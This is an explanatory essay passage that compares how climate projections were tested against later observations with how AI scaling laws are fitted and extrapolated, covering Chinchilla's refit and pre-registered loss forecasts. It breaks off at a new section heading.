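The two models fit the past equally well, but their projections differ by more than a degree. In Model A, strong aerosol cooling offsets the extra warming from a high sensitivity, so the models diverge only when the air gets cleaner and greenhouse gases dominate.

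Real models have shown signs of this trade-off. Hourdin and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis by Jeffrey Kiehl, which found that models with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing, so their simulated warmings agreed better than their sensitivities did. The pattern could have other explanations, and it was less clear in the next generation of models.

A more principled choice can leave a model with a worse match to the temperature record, as happened with one American model. It simulated too little warming over the twentieth century because its aerosols brightened clouds strongly. After finalizing the released version, its developers found that they could get realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but the size needed was smaller than observations support.

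### Where the range of 2.5 to 4°C comes from

The IPCC combined several kinds of evidence for its 2021 estimates because no single model or record is conclusive. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, which has about two chances in three of containing the true value, and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, which has a 90% chance. For the transient climate response, the best estimate is 1.8°C and the likely range is 1.4 to 2.2°C. The likely range for sensitivity is much narrower than the 1.5 to 4.5°C that Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, lists for the IPCC's first three assessments.

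Forster and colleagues drew on four lines of evidence:

- **Physical processes.** Researchers estimate each feedback separately, from theory, satellite data and detailed simulations, and add them up.
- **The instrumental record.** They take the forcing since the nineteenth century, subtract the heat still going into the ocean, and divide by the measured warming to get λ.
- **Ancient climates.** Ice ages and warm periods show how temperature responded to large changes in carbon dioxide and ice, though estimates of both the temperature and the forcing are rough.
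- **Emergent constraints.** Across a set of models, some feature of today's climate may vary along with sensitivity. Measuring that feature in the real world then suggests which models to believe.

Measured warming is good evidence against low climate sensitivities but not against high ones. Some regions, such as parts of the tropical Pacific, have warmed slowly, and clouds there may amplify warming more once those regions catch up. A sensitivity calculated from the last 150 years could therefore be too low.

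Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty in the first line of evidence. Forster and colleagues give a range for cloud feedback of −0.10 to 0.94 watts per square metre per degree, around the central value of 0.42 used in the last section. With everything else at its central value, the low end of that range gives a sensitivity of 2.4°C and the high end gives 6.2°C. Because these results are so far apart, the IPCC needed the other evidence, and even with it could not exclude values above 5°C.

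Models disagree for the same reason. Quanta Magazine reports that more than half of the variation among their predictions comes from how they treat clouds. The physicist George Matheou says in the same article that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover can change the warming by several degrees.

### Models that ran too hot

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres all simulate the same scenarios. The IPCC used to average the results and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty. This worked fairly well until the sixth round, CMIP6, which supplied the models for the IPCC's 2021 assessment.

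Many of the new models were more sensitive than the old ones. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and that 27% exceeded the most sensitive model of the previous round. Forster and colleagues trace some of the increase to clouds outside the tropics. Modellers had changed how they simulated these clouds to match satellite observations better, which strengthened the cloud feedback. In some models, simulating today's clouds more realistically therefore made the forecast less believable. Several of the hottest models simulated recent warming or the last ice age poorly.

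The new models' average did not look too warm in hindcasts, however. It showed slightly less historical warming than the previous round's average, because stronger aerosol cooling offset the new models' higher sensitivity, as in Model A above.

To deal with the problem, the IPCC gave more weight to models that agreed with observed warming and combined the result with a simpler model set to the assessed sensitivity range. According to Carbon Brief, this lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the scenario, compared with a plain average of the models. Researchers can get nearly the same result by dropping every model whose transient response falls outside 1.4 to 2.2°C, which excludes about 40% of them.

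The correction was reasonable, but it made the official projections more empirical, because they now depend partly on past temperatures. A good match with past warming is therefore no longer evidence for them, and only later temperatures can test them.

### Heat still entering the ocean

Projections can also be checked against Earth's energy imbalance, which is the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it loses to space. This check depends less on the weather of particular years. About 91% of the surplus heat goes into the ocean. Forster and colleagues estimate that the imbalance averaged 0.50 watts per square metre from 1971 to 2006 and 0.79 from 2006 to 2018. A sensitivity of 3°C corresponds to a λ of about 1.3, so with an imbalance of 0.79, Earth would warm by roughly another 0.6°C even if the forcing stayed constant.

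Satellites have since recorded the imbalance rising further, to around 1 watt per square metre or more, and 2024 was about 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Quanta Magazine reported in 2026 that the world had warmed by roughly half a degree since October 2008. That rate, about 0.3°C per decade, compares with 0.17°C per decade from 1970 to 2000 in NASA's record. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the acceleration because 2008 was a cool year for its time.

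Cleaner air probably accounts for part of the change. Forster and colleagues estimate that aerosol forcing weakened from −1.3 watts per square metre in 2014 to −1.1 in 2019, mainly because emissions changed. Scientists disagree about how much of the rest comes from natural variation and how much from a loss of cloud in response to warming. The answer matters for later decades because a fall in pollution removes a cooling influence only once, while a stronger cloud feedback would mean that the sensitivity is higher than 3°C.

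### Seventeen old projections

Nobody could have tuned projections published decades ago to temperatures that had not yet occurred, so they avoid the main weakness of hindcasts. For their 2020 paper *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues collected every such projection they could find that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. They found 14 in eleven papers from 1970 to 1993 and three more in the IPCC's first three assessments. They compared each with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection.

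A projection counted as consistent with observations if its rate of warming was statistically indistinguishable from the observed rate. Ten of the 17 projections met this criterion. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

To separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the calculated response, Hausfather and colleagues calculated an *implied transient climate response*:

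TCR_implied = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT/ΔF is the warming per unit of forcing from human activity, calculated as the slope of temperature against forcing. F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. A projection that assumed twice the real growth in forcing, and therefore projected twice the real warming, would have the same implied response as the real world. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

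The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988, the year he testified about it to the US Senate. Scenario B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible of their three scenarios, had about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons. Halocarbons are industrial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons, and governments restricted many of them under the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

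Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the projected warming per unit of forcing was still about 21% too high. Overestimated forcing therefore accounts for a little over half of the error. The remaining error falls within the uncertainty of the observations, so Scenario B passes the second test. But an error in this direction is expected from a model with a high climate sensitivity, which Hausfather gives as 4.2°C.

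The method works badly when forcing stops rising. In Scenario C, emissions fell so far that forcing was roughly constant after 2000, but the simulated planet kept warming because the ocean was still responding to earlier forcing. Dividing that warming by a near-zero change in forcing gives an implied response that is much too high, so Scenario C fails even though it came from the same model as Scenario B.

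Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection gets 1, and one that does no better than a forecast of no change gets 0. A score of 0.7 means roughly that the projected warming trend differed from the observed trend by 30%.

| Projection | Skill: warming over time | Skill: warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
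| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average score is 0.69 by either measure. Correcting for forcing raised the scores of projections that had assumed too much forcing, but lowered the scores of others that had been accurate because their errors cancelled out.

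These results are weaker evidence than 17 independent tests would be, because three of the projections came from one model of Hansen's and several early ones took their climate sensitivity from models like Manabe's. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. also objected in 2008 that forecasts that disagree with one another can't all be right, in a comment he reposted under Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). Different assumptions about emissions explain much of the disagreement, but he has a point about the test, because quite different rates of warming can all count as consistent with observations over a short and noisy period.

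Part of the mismatch also comes from the measurements. Model averages usually use air temperature everywhere, while the observed records use water temperature at sea, which has risen more slowly. Hausfather found that warming from 1970 to 2016 was 16% faster in the models in the IPCC's 2013 report than in observations, but only 9% faster when he used water temperature at sea for the models too.

### Errors that cancelled, and errors that did not

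The ocean delays the planet's response to rising carbon dioxide by decades. Most forecasters in the early 1970s assumed no delay, so their warming per unit of forcing was too high. Most of them also left out methane and the other greenhouse gases, which made their forcing too low. These two errors offset each other most in Mitchell's 1970 projection, which has one of the best scores for temperature and one of the worst for the response to forcing.

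Wallace Broecker of Columbia University made a similar forecast in 1975, when the world seemed to be cooling. He wrote that the cooling would soon "give way to a pronounced warming induced by carbon dioxide". His model left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming and all greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Hausfather thinks leaving out the other gases made little difference, because aerosols, which Broecker also left out, roughly cancelled their effect after 1970. Broecker's carbon dioxide projection for 2000 was close, at 373 parts per million against an actual 370. For 2016 he projected 424 against an actual 404, and by then his projected temperatures were well above those observed.

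John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office forecast 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and the observed warming was between 0.51 and 0.56°C. His forecast does well on both measures, but Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the 2020 comparison, thinks that success was somewhat lucky.

The clearest failure is a 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, which showed far too little warming even though it was also based on physics. Gavin Schmidt attributes the error mainly to two omissions. They did not account for the stratosphere cooling as carbon dioxide increased, and a cooler stratosphere sends less heat to space, so they underestimated the forcing. They also left out water vapour's absorption of sunlight, which increases as the air becomes more humid.

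Schneider himself identified the problem in 1975, before clear warming had contradicted the forecast. He and Starley Thompson repeated the calculation in 1981 and got a much more accurate projection, with a skill score of 0.76 for warming over time. The first forecast was wrong even though it was based on physics, but the physics gave other scientists specific steps to check. If the forecast had been a line drawn through past temperatures, there would have been no missing process to find, and only new temperatures could have shown the mistake.

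### Extending the trend in 1970

A forecast of no change is easy to beat, so the physics should also be compared with a fitted curve. In 1970, someone could have fitted a straight line to the previous 30 years of global temperature and extended it to 2000. The table shows the result using NASA's record, Schmidt, Ruedy and colleagues' *Global Annual Temperature Anomalies (Land + Ocean)*. The observed warming is also the slope of a fitted line multiplied by 30 years, so that one unusual year doesn't affect the result much.

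| Forecast | Change from 1970 to 2000 (°C) |
|---|---|
| Trend of 1940–1970, extended | −0.11 |
| Trend of 1880–1970, extended | +0.11 |
| Manabe's physical model | +0.57 |
| What happened | +0.51 |

Extrapolating the last 30 years of data gave the wrong direction, while using the whole record from 1880 gave the right direction but only about a fifth of the warming. In a separate record from the research group Berkeley Earth, the 1940–1970 trend also gave the wrong direction, with a projected change of −0.04°C against an actual warming of 0.49°C.

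Manabe's figure comes from *The Dependence of Atmospheric Temperature on the Concentration of Carbon Dioxide* (1970), in which he used the column model from the last section to calculate 0.8°C of warming by the end of the twentieth century. According to The Why Axis' *A Nobel Prize winning prediction*, this warming is measured from 1900 and includes 0.57°C projected for after 1970.

The table overstates how well curve-fitting would have done in 1970, because it uses better global data than anyone had then. According to NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis (GISTEMP v4)*, most analyses before 1980 covered only the northern latitudes, which had cooled more than the rest of the world. Skeptical Science's *Lessons from Past Predictions* quotes Hansen's 1981 estimate that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 0.5°C between 1940 and 1970. Extending that trend would have predicted another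 half a degree of cooling.

Manabe could not have explained the cooling with his model either, because pollution probably caused much of it and the model had no aerosols. A sceptic in 1970 could fairly have said that carbon dioxide had been rising for 30 years without any sign of the warming Manabe predicted. Manabe expected warming because the physics of carbon dioxide held regardless of what else was affecting the climate, and because its forcing would keep growing.

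He was also lucky to come so close. Like other projections of its time, his left out the ocean's delay and all gases other than carbon dioxide, and these errors offset each other. Its skill drops from 0.84 to 0.51 once the forcing is corrected. The physics accounts for his getting the direction and approximate size of the warming right, but not for the match to within a tenth of a degree.

Plotting temperature against the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, instead of against the date, would have given a better empirical forecast. The concentration rose from about 291 parts per million in 1880 to 326 in 1970. A line fitted to those years and extended to the actual concentration in 2000, 370 parts per million, gives about 0.36°C of warming after 1970, or 70% of what happened. This forecast is still a fitted line, and it doesn't use absorption spectra or model the layers of the atmosphere.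 But in 1970 the temperature record alone gave little reason to choose carbon dioxide as the variable, and the reason for using its logarithm came from Arrhenius and the physicists who followed him.

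## How is a scaling law fitted and extended?

AI developers forecast loss by fitting a curve that relates it to model size, data or compute, then extending that curve. Someone in 1970 could have forecast warming from carbon dioxide in much the same way, but AI developers can also choose their data points, because they can train as many small models as they can afford before committing to a large one.

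### The procedure

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the work before a forecast into the first four of these steps:

1. Choose a recipe, meaning the network design, the mix of text and the training settings, and decide how each should change as models grow.
2. Train models of different sizes on different amounts of text.
3. Measure the loss of every model on the same unseen text.
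4. Choose a formula and find the constants that bring it closest to the measured losses.
5. Put the size and data of the planned run into the formula and read off its loss.

The fourth step is difficult because the most common formula has five constants, and no equation gives their best values directly. A program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants in small steps until the fit stops improving. It then repeats the search from other guesses, because a single search can stop before finding the best values. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used a grid of 4,500 starting points. It compared the logarithms of predicted and observed losses using the Huber loss, a scoring rule that gives large misses less weight than squaring them would, so a few odd runs have less effect on the curve.

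### The first formulas

Hestness, Narang and colleagues made the first broad set of measurements at the Chinese company Baidu, covering translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). For each task they cut the training data into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model for each. This took roughly 50 years of processor time.

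Hestness and colleagues found that the error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four areas. Earlier theory had predicted a power law, but mostly with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, and the measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data if the exponent is 0.5, and about 20,000 times as much if it is 0.07. Better network designs reduced the error without increasing the exponent.

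Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a separate power law in model size, data and compute when the other resources were plentiful, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 respectively. Their formulas set no minimum loss, although they noted that loss must level off before it reaches zero. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cites this figure to argue that scaling is predictable but very inefficient.

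Kaplan and colleagues also found that, as the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. A developer with a thousand times the compute should therefore train a model about 155 times as large on about 6.5 times as much text. Developers of the next few large models roughly followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

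Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and proposed a formula that covers size and data together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. They justified the three terms with a standard statistical argument that splits a model's error into these parts. Results for simpler cases suggested that both exponents would be near one half, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. Theory had again helped with the equation's form but not its constants.

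### Finding the best split

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally, which means that

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C ≈ 6ND gives a best model size that grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The exponents therefore determine how the split between model size and training data changes as the compute budget grows, and the coefficients set the split at any particular budget.

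Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in two other ways that don't need the formula. In one, they trained each model size for four lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The losses for one budget form a valley when plotted against size, with the best size at the bottom, because smaller models lack capacity and larger ones are trained on too little text.

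The two direct methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49, and the formula gave 0.46. All three mean that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a thousand times the compute calls for a model roughly 32 times as large, trained on roughly 32 times as much text. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

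### Why the advice differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run. A loss recorded partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looks worse than it is.

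*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. It first reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets, then made one correction at a time.

| Setup, with each change added to those above | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
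| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 by measuring 0.88 and then adjusting it for the effect of *batch size*, the amount of text used in each training step.

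The largest correction comes from counting the compute used by a model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out, which understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. A separate error came from the warm-up, which lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. The smallest models should have finished training before it ended. They needed extra text to get past it, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly as compute increased. Hoffmann suspected the learning-rate schedule, but correcting it moved the exponent by only 0.03.

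Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training runs at Kaplan's model sizes and, like Kaplan, left out the parameters tied to the vocabulary. Fitting these runs gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. They attribute more of the gap to parameter counting than Porian and colleagues do, but both groups consider it the largest single cause, and neither found that the learning-rate schedule matters much.

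The quality of the fit would not have revealed the mistake. In Porian's reproduction, Kaplan's method gave an almost perfect straight line on logarithmic axes, with an R² of at least 0.998 (1 is perfect). Pearce and Song show that the relation Kaplan measured actually bends, so it is not a true power law, but the bend is too slight to notice over a limited range of small models.

### A worked example

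Chinchilla has N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. Hoffmann's published formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870 = 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. Adding both terms to the formula's constant gives a predicted loss of 1.937.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula again. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, using the position of each dot for size and compute and its colour for the loss. Their result was

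L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The table compares the two fits for Chinchilla and for two larger runs that keep its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.

| | Hoffmann, published | Besiroglu refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| **Chinchilla's predicted loss** | **1.937** | **1.974** |
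| Ten times the size and data (100 times the compute) | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| A hundred times the size and data (10,000 times the compute) | 1.752 | 1.848 |

The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla's loss differ by only 0.037, or 2%, because the refit's smaller data term largely offsets its higher floor. The floors differ by 0.127, more than three times as much. Under the published fit, a larger model and more data could lower Chinchilla's loss by up to 0.25, compared with 0.16 under the refit. At 100 times the compute, the published fit predicts a loss slightly below the refit's floor, and the refit implies that no model trained this way could reach that loss.

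By the refit, a developer would need about 4.6 times Chinchilla's compute to reduce the loss by even 2%, from 1.974 to 1.937.

The two fits also imply different ways to split compute between parameters and text. Under the published formula, 1% more text would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.00046 and 1% more parameters would lower it by 0.00028, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Under the refit, the two gains are almost equal. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter under their fit and about 70 under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's other two methods had given roughly 20, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla.

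The original fit was wrong because the program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop searching too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed that the published range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow, and calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With unrounded constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.921, so the rounding happened to bring the published formula's prediction for Chinchilla closer to the refit's.

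### What no theory settles

**The formula.** In Hoffmann's formula, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues had combined size and data differently:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the benefit of more data depends on the model's size. Researchers still use versions of both formulas. *Skaling* (2026) tests a hybrid in which data and model size also interact, using the Farseer family of models. The hybrid's error was about half that of Hoffmann's formula within the range of the fitted runs, but nearly the same at the furthest extrapolation.

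The exponents are also open to dispute. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed both at one third for theoretical reasons (discussed in a later section) and still got a good fit to the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered.

Researchers fitting a scaling law must decide which training runs to exclude. Liu and Gore excluded models that had trained on too little text. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Such exclusions are reasonable if the formula holds only for well-trained models, but nobody can yet calculate how much training a model needs to count as well-trained.

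The choice of training runs also matters. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas to runs with a single ratio and uses them to predict runs with other ratios. The predictions had an average R² of 0.78 with Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 with Kaplan's.

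**The learning-rate schedule.** Porian and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate during training substantially reduces the loss, even in their larger runs, but hardly changes the best split of compute between model size and data. Developers therefore need to account for the schedule when predicting the loss, but can nearly ignore it when choosing a model size. Recording several losses along a single run saves money, but *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) explains that this biases the usual formula because the learning rate has not yet come down when those losses are recorded. The paper proposes a formula that takes the schedule into account.

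Hoffmann's formula includes a floor, as does the curve that OpenAI fitted to predict GPT-4's loss (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023), but Kaplan's formulas do not. Omitting the floor changes the exponent. A plain power law fitted to the total losses in the first section's invented table would have an exponent of about 0.03 instead of 0.1. Pearce and Song find that the missing floor helps to explain why Kaplan's exponent for compute was 0.057 by one measure and Hoffmann's was 0.178. They recommend including a floor, but its height has to be estimated from the fit because nobody has independently measured how unpredictable text is.

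### How far apart can equally good fits be?

Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much two researchers' forecasts could differ if they agreed on the formula, the runs and the scoring rule. They took four sets of real training runs, fitted Hoffmann's formula to each by the usual method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended these fits to 300 times the largest run's compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

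Part of this spread arose because the usual search method missed the best possible fit, leaving a fitting error between 2% and 180% higher than necessary. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed this with an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any set of constants in each box could have. It discards a box if that error is larger than the error of the best fit found so far, and keeps splitting the remaining boxes until none could contain a much better fit.

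Better searching doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75 in compute. These are the extremes among acceptable fits, so two researchers would usually disagree by less. But the usual method returns a single curve and doesn't show that others fit almost as well. A theory that fixed even the exponents would rule out many of the other curves, and this is probably the most direct way understanding the mechanism could improve these forecasts.

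The advice on splitting compute has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately changes Hoffmann's analysis in various ways and confirms the original guidance. For scaling laws in general, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that differences in the formula, training and fitting can significantly change the conclusions. Many of the papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. The survey offers a reporting checklist but doesn't prescribe a fitting procedure, because no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

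### Curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because developers usually measure success instead of loss. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and recorded its *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. They tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

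R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Khatri and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve for practical reasons. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and they found that the curve gave more stable fits than a power law. They also left out roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours of each run because the early points made the fit less stable.

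The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the 0.02 margin of error estimated from three repeats of the same recipe. Some recipes that looked better early on had lower ceilings, so it would be a mistake to choose a recipe from short runs alone.

These curves also extend much less far beyond the data they were fitted to. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000, a factor of two. Marin's pretraining forecast extended its curve by a factor of 300.

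*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most projects. Other researchers therefore fit a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. The line must eventually fail because it passes 100%, while fitting an S-curve requires estimating its ceiling before the data show it. Both the line and the S-curve fit the existing points with an average R² above 0.99. Extending them to twice the compute worked well in mathematics and less consistently in coding and planning.

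*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the older formula, a power law with a floor, for models that learn to act as agents. It tries 400 possible floors, fits a straight line to the logarithms for each, and keeps the floor that gives the best fit. The three fitted exponents range from about 0.11 to 0.42. Each curve has three constants but is fitted to only six amounts of data, with three runs at each, so the results provide only a weak check on the choice of formula.

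### Compute spent on answers

A developer can also use more compute after training, when the model answers a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this test-time scaling, which includes repeated attempts, longer reasoning and searching among partial solutions. Forethought describes how the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, rose on competition mathematics in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, both for training and for answering. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore took several times as much compute as the last.

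The best split between model size and training data changes when the compute used to answer questions is included. Generating a token takes a model with N parameters about 2N operations, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a program can check the answers, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 36% of the time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) notes that Hoffmann's approach and most of its successors assume a model that answers each question once. When it fits training and repeated attempts together, the best choice is a smaller model trained on far more text than Hoffmann's formula recommends. The right split depends on how many attempts people will make with the finished model, which the developer has to guess before training begins.

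## How well have scaling laws predicted new training runs?

Most papers on scaling laws test a fit on *held-out* runs, which are finished runs that the researchers left out of the fit. These tests share the weakness of climate hindcasts, because the researchers already have the results when they choose a formula and decide which runs to exclude. Forecasting a run before it finishes is a stricter test, and developers have published only a few such forecasts.

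### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known case is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, described in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results. The company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report says the forecast had "high accuracy" and shows it on a chart, but gives no numerical error. Outsiders can't check the claim because OpenAI didn't publish the forecast beforehand and kept the model's size, data and compute secret.

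Marin's 2026 forecast is smaller but much easier to check, because the project registered it publicly and released the models. As Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* explains, the project first wrote a recipe that sets a model's size and training settings for any compute budget, so that its small and large models follow the same rules. To put the forecast's 0.2% error in perspective, Besiroglu's refit of Hoffmann's formula from the last section implies that lowering the loss by 0.2% at Chinchilla's scale takes about 15% more compute.

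Marin's other registered forecast, a loss of 2.252, was for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time. Its final loss was lower than forecast, which Liang presents as a success. The lower loss was good for the developers, but an error in either direction counts against a scaling law's accuracy.

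In a similar test, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted Hoffmann-style curves to small models of particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. The researchers then trained five larger models and compared their losses with the curve.

| Forecast | Extrapolation in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | At least 10,000 times | "High accuracy", no figure given |
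| Marin, 25 billion parameters (2026) | About 300 times | Within 0.2% |
| Marin, mixture of experts (2026) | No figure given | Loss lower than forecast |
| Five particle-physics models (2026) | Up to 113 times | Average error 0.26%, largest 0.66% |

These results are impressive, but four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. They are probably also a favourable sample, since a company has little reason to publish a bad forecast it made in private. Registering forecasts publicly solves this problem only if developers do it routinely.

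### How quickly the uncertainty grows

Held-out tests are weaker evidence, but there are many more of them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports successful predictions for runs with up to 1,000 times the compute of those used to fit its formula. The formula is based on a simplified model of training and accounts for batch size and the number of training steps as well as model size. It predicted the held-out losses better than Hoffmann's formula. This is modest evidence that even a rough account of the mechanism can improve a forecast.

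Hoffmann's formula doesn't always extrapolate well, even over small increases in scale. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), a baseline of this type overestimated the loss of the largest held-out models, which had only about a billion parameters.

Forecast errors grow with the distance extrapolated, even if the formula is right. Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the logarithm of the extrapolation factor increases. If the fitted exponent is too high by 0.01, the forecast for the loss above the floor is too low by a factor of 300^0.01, or about 1.06, at 300 times the compute. At 10,000 times the compute, the factor is about 1.10. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this error.

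Researchers often publish a confidence interval with a forecast, but the interval usually assumes that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) tested standard intervals on simulated training runs. Beyond the fitted range of compute, where forecasts matter most, the intervals contained the true loss less often than they should have, so a developer who relied on them would be overconfident.

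### Curves that bend

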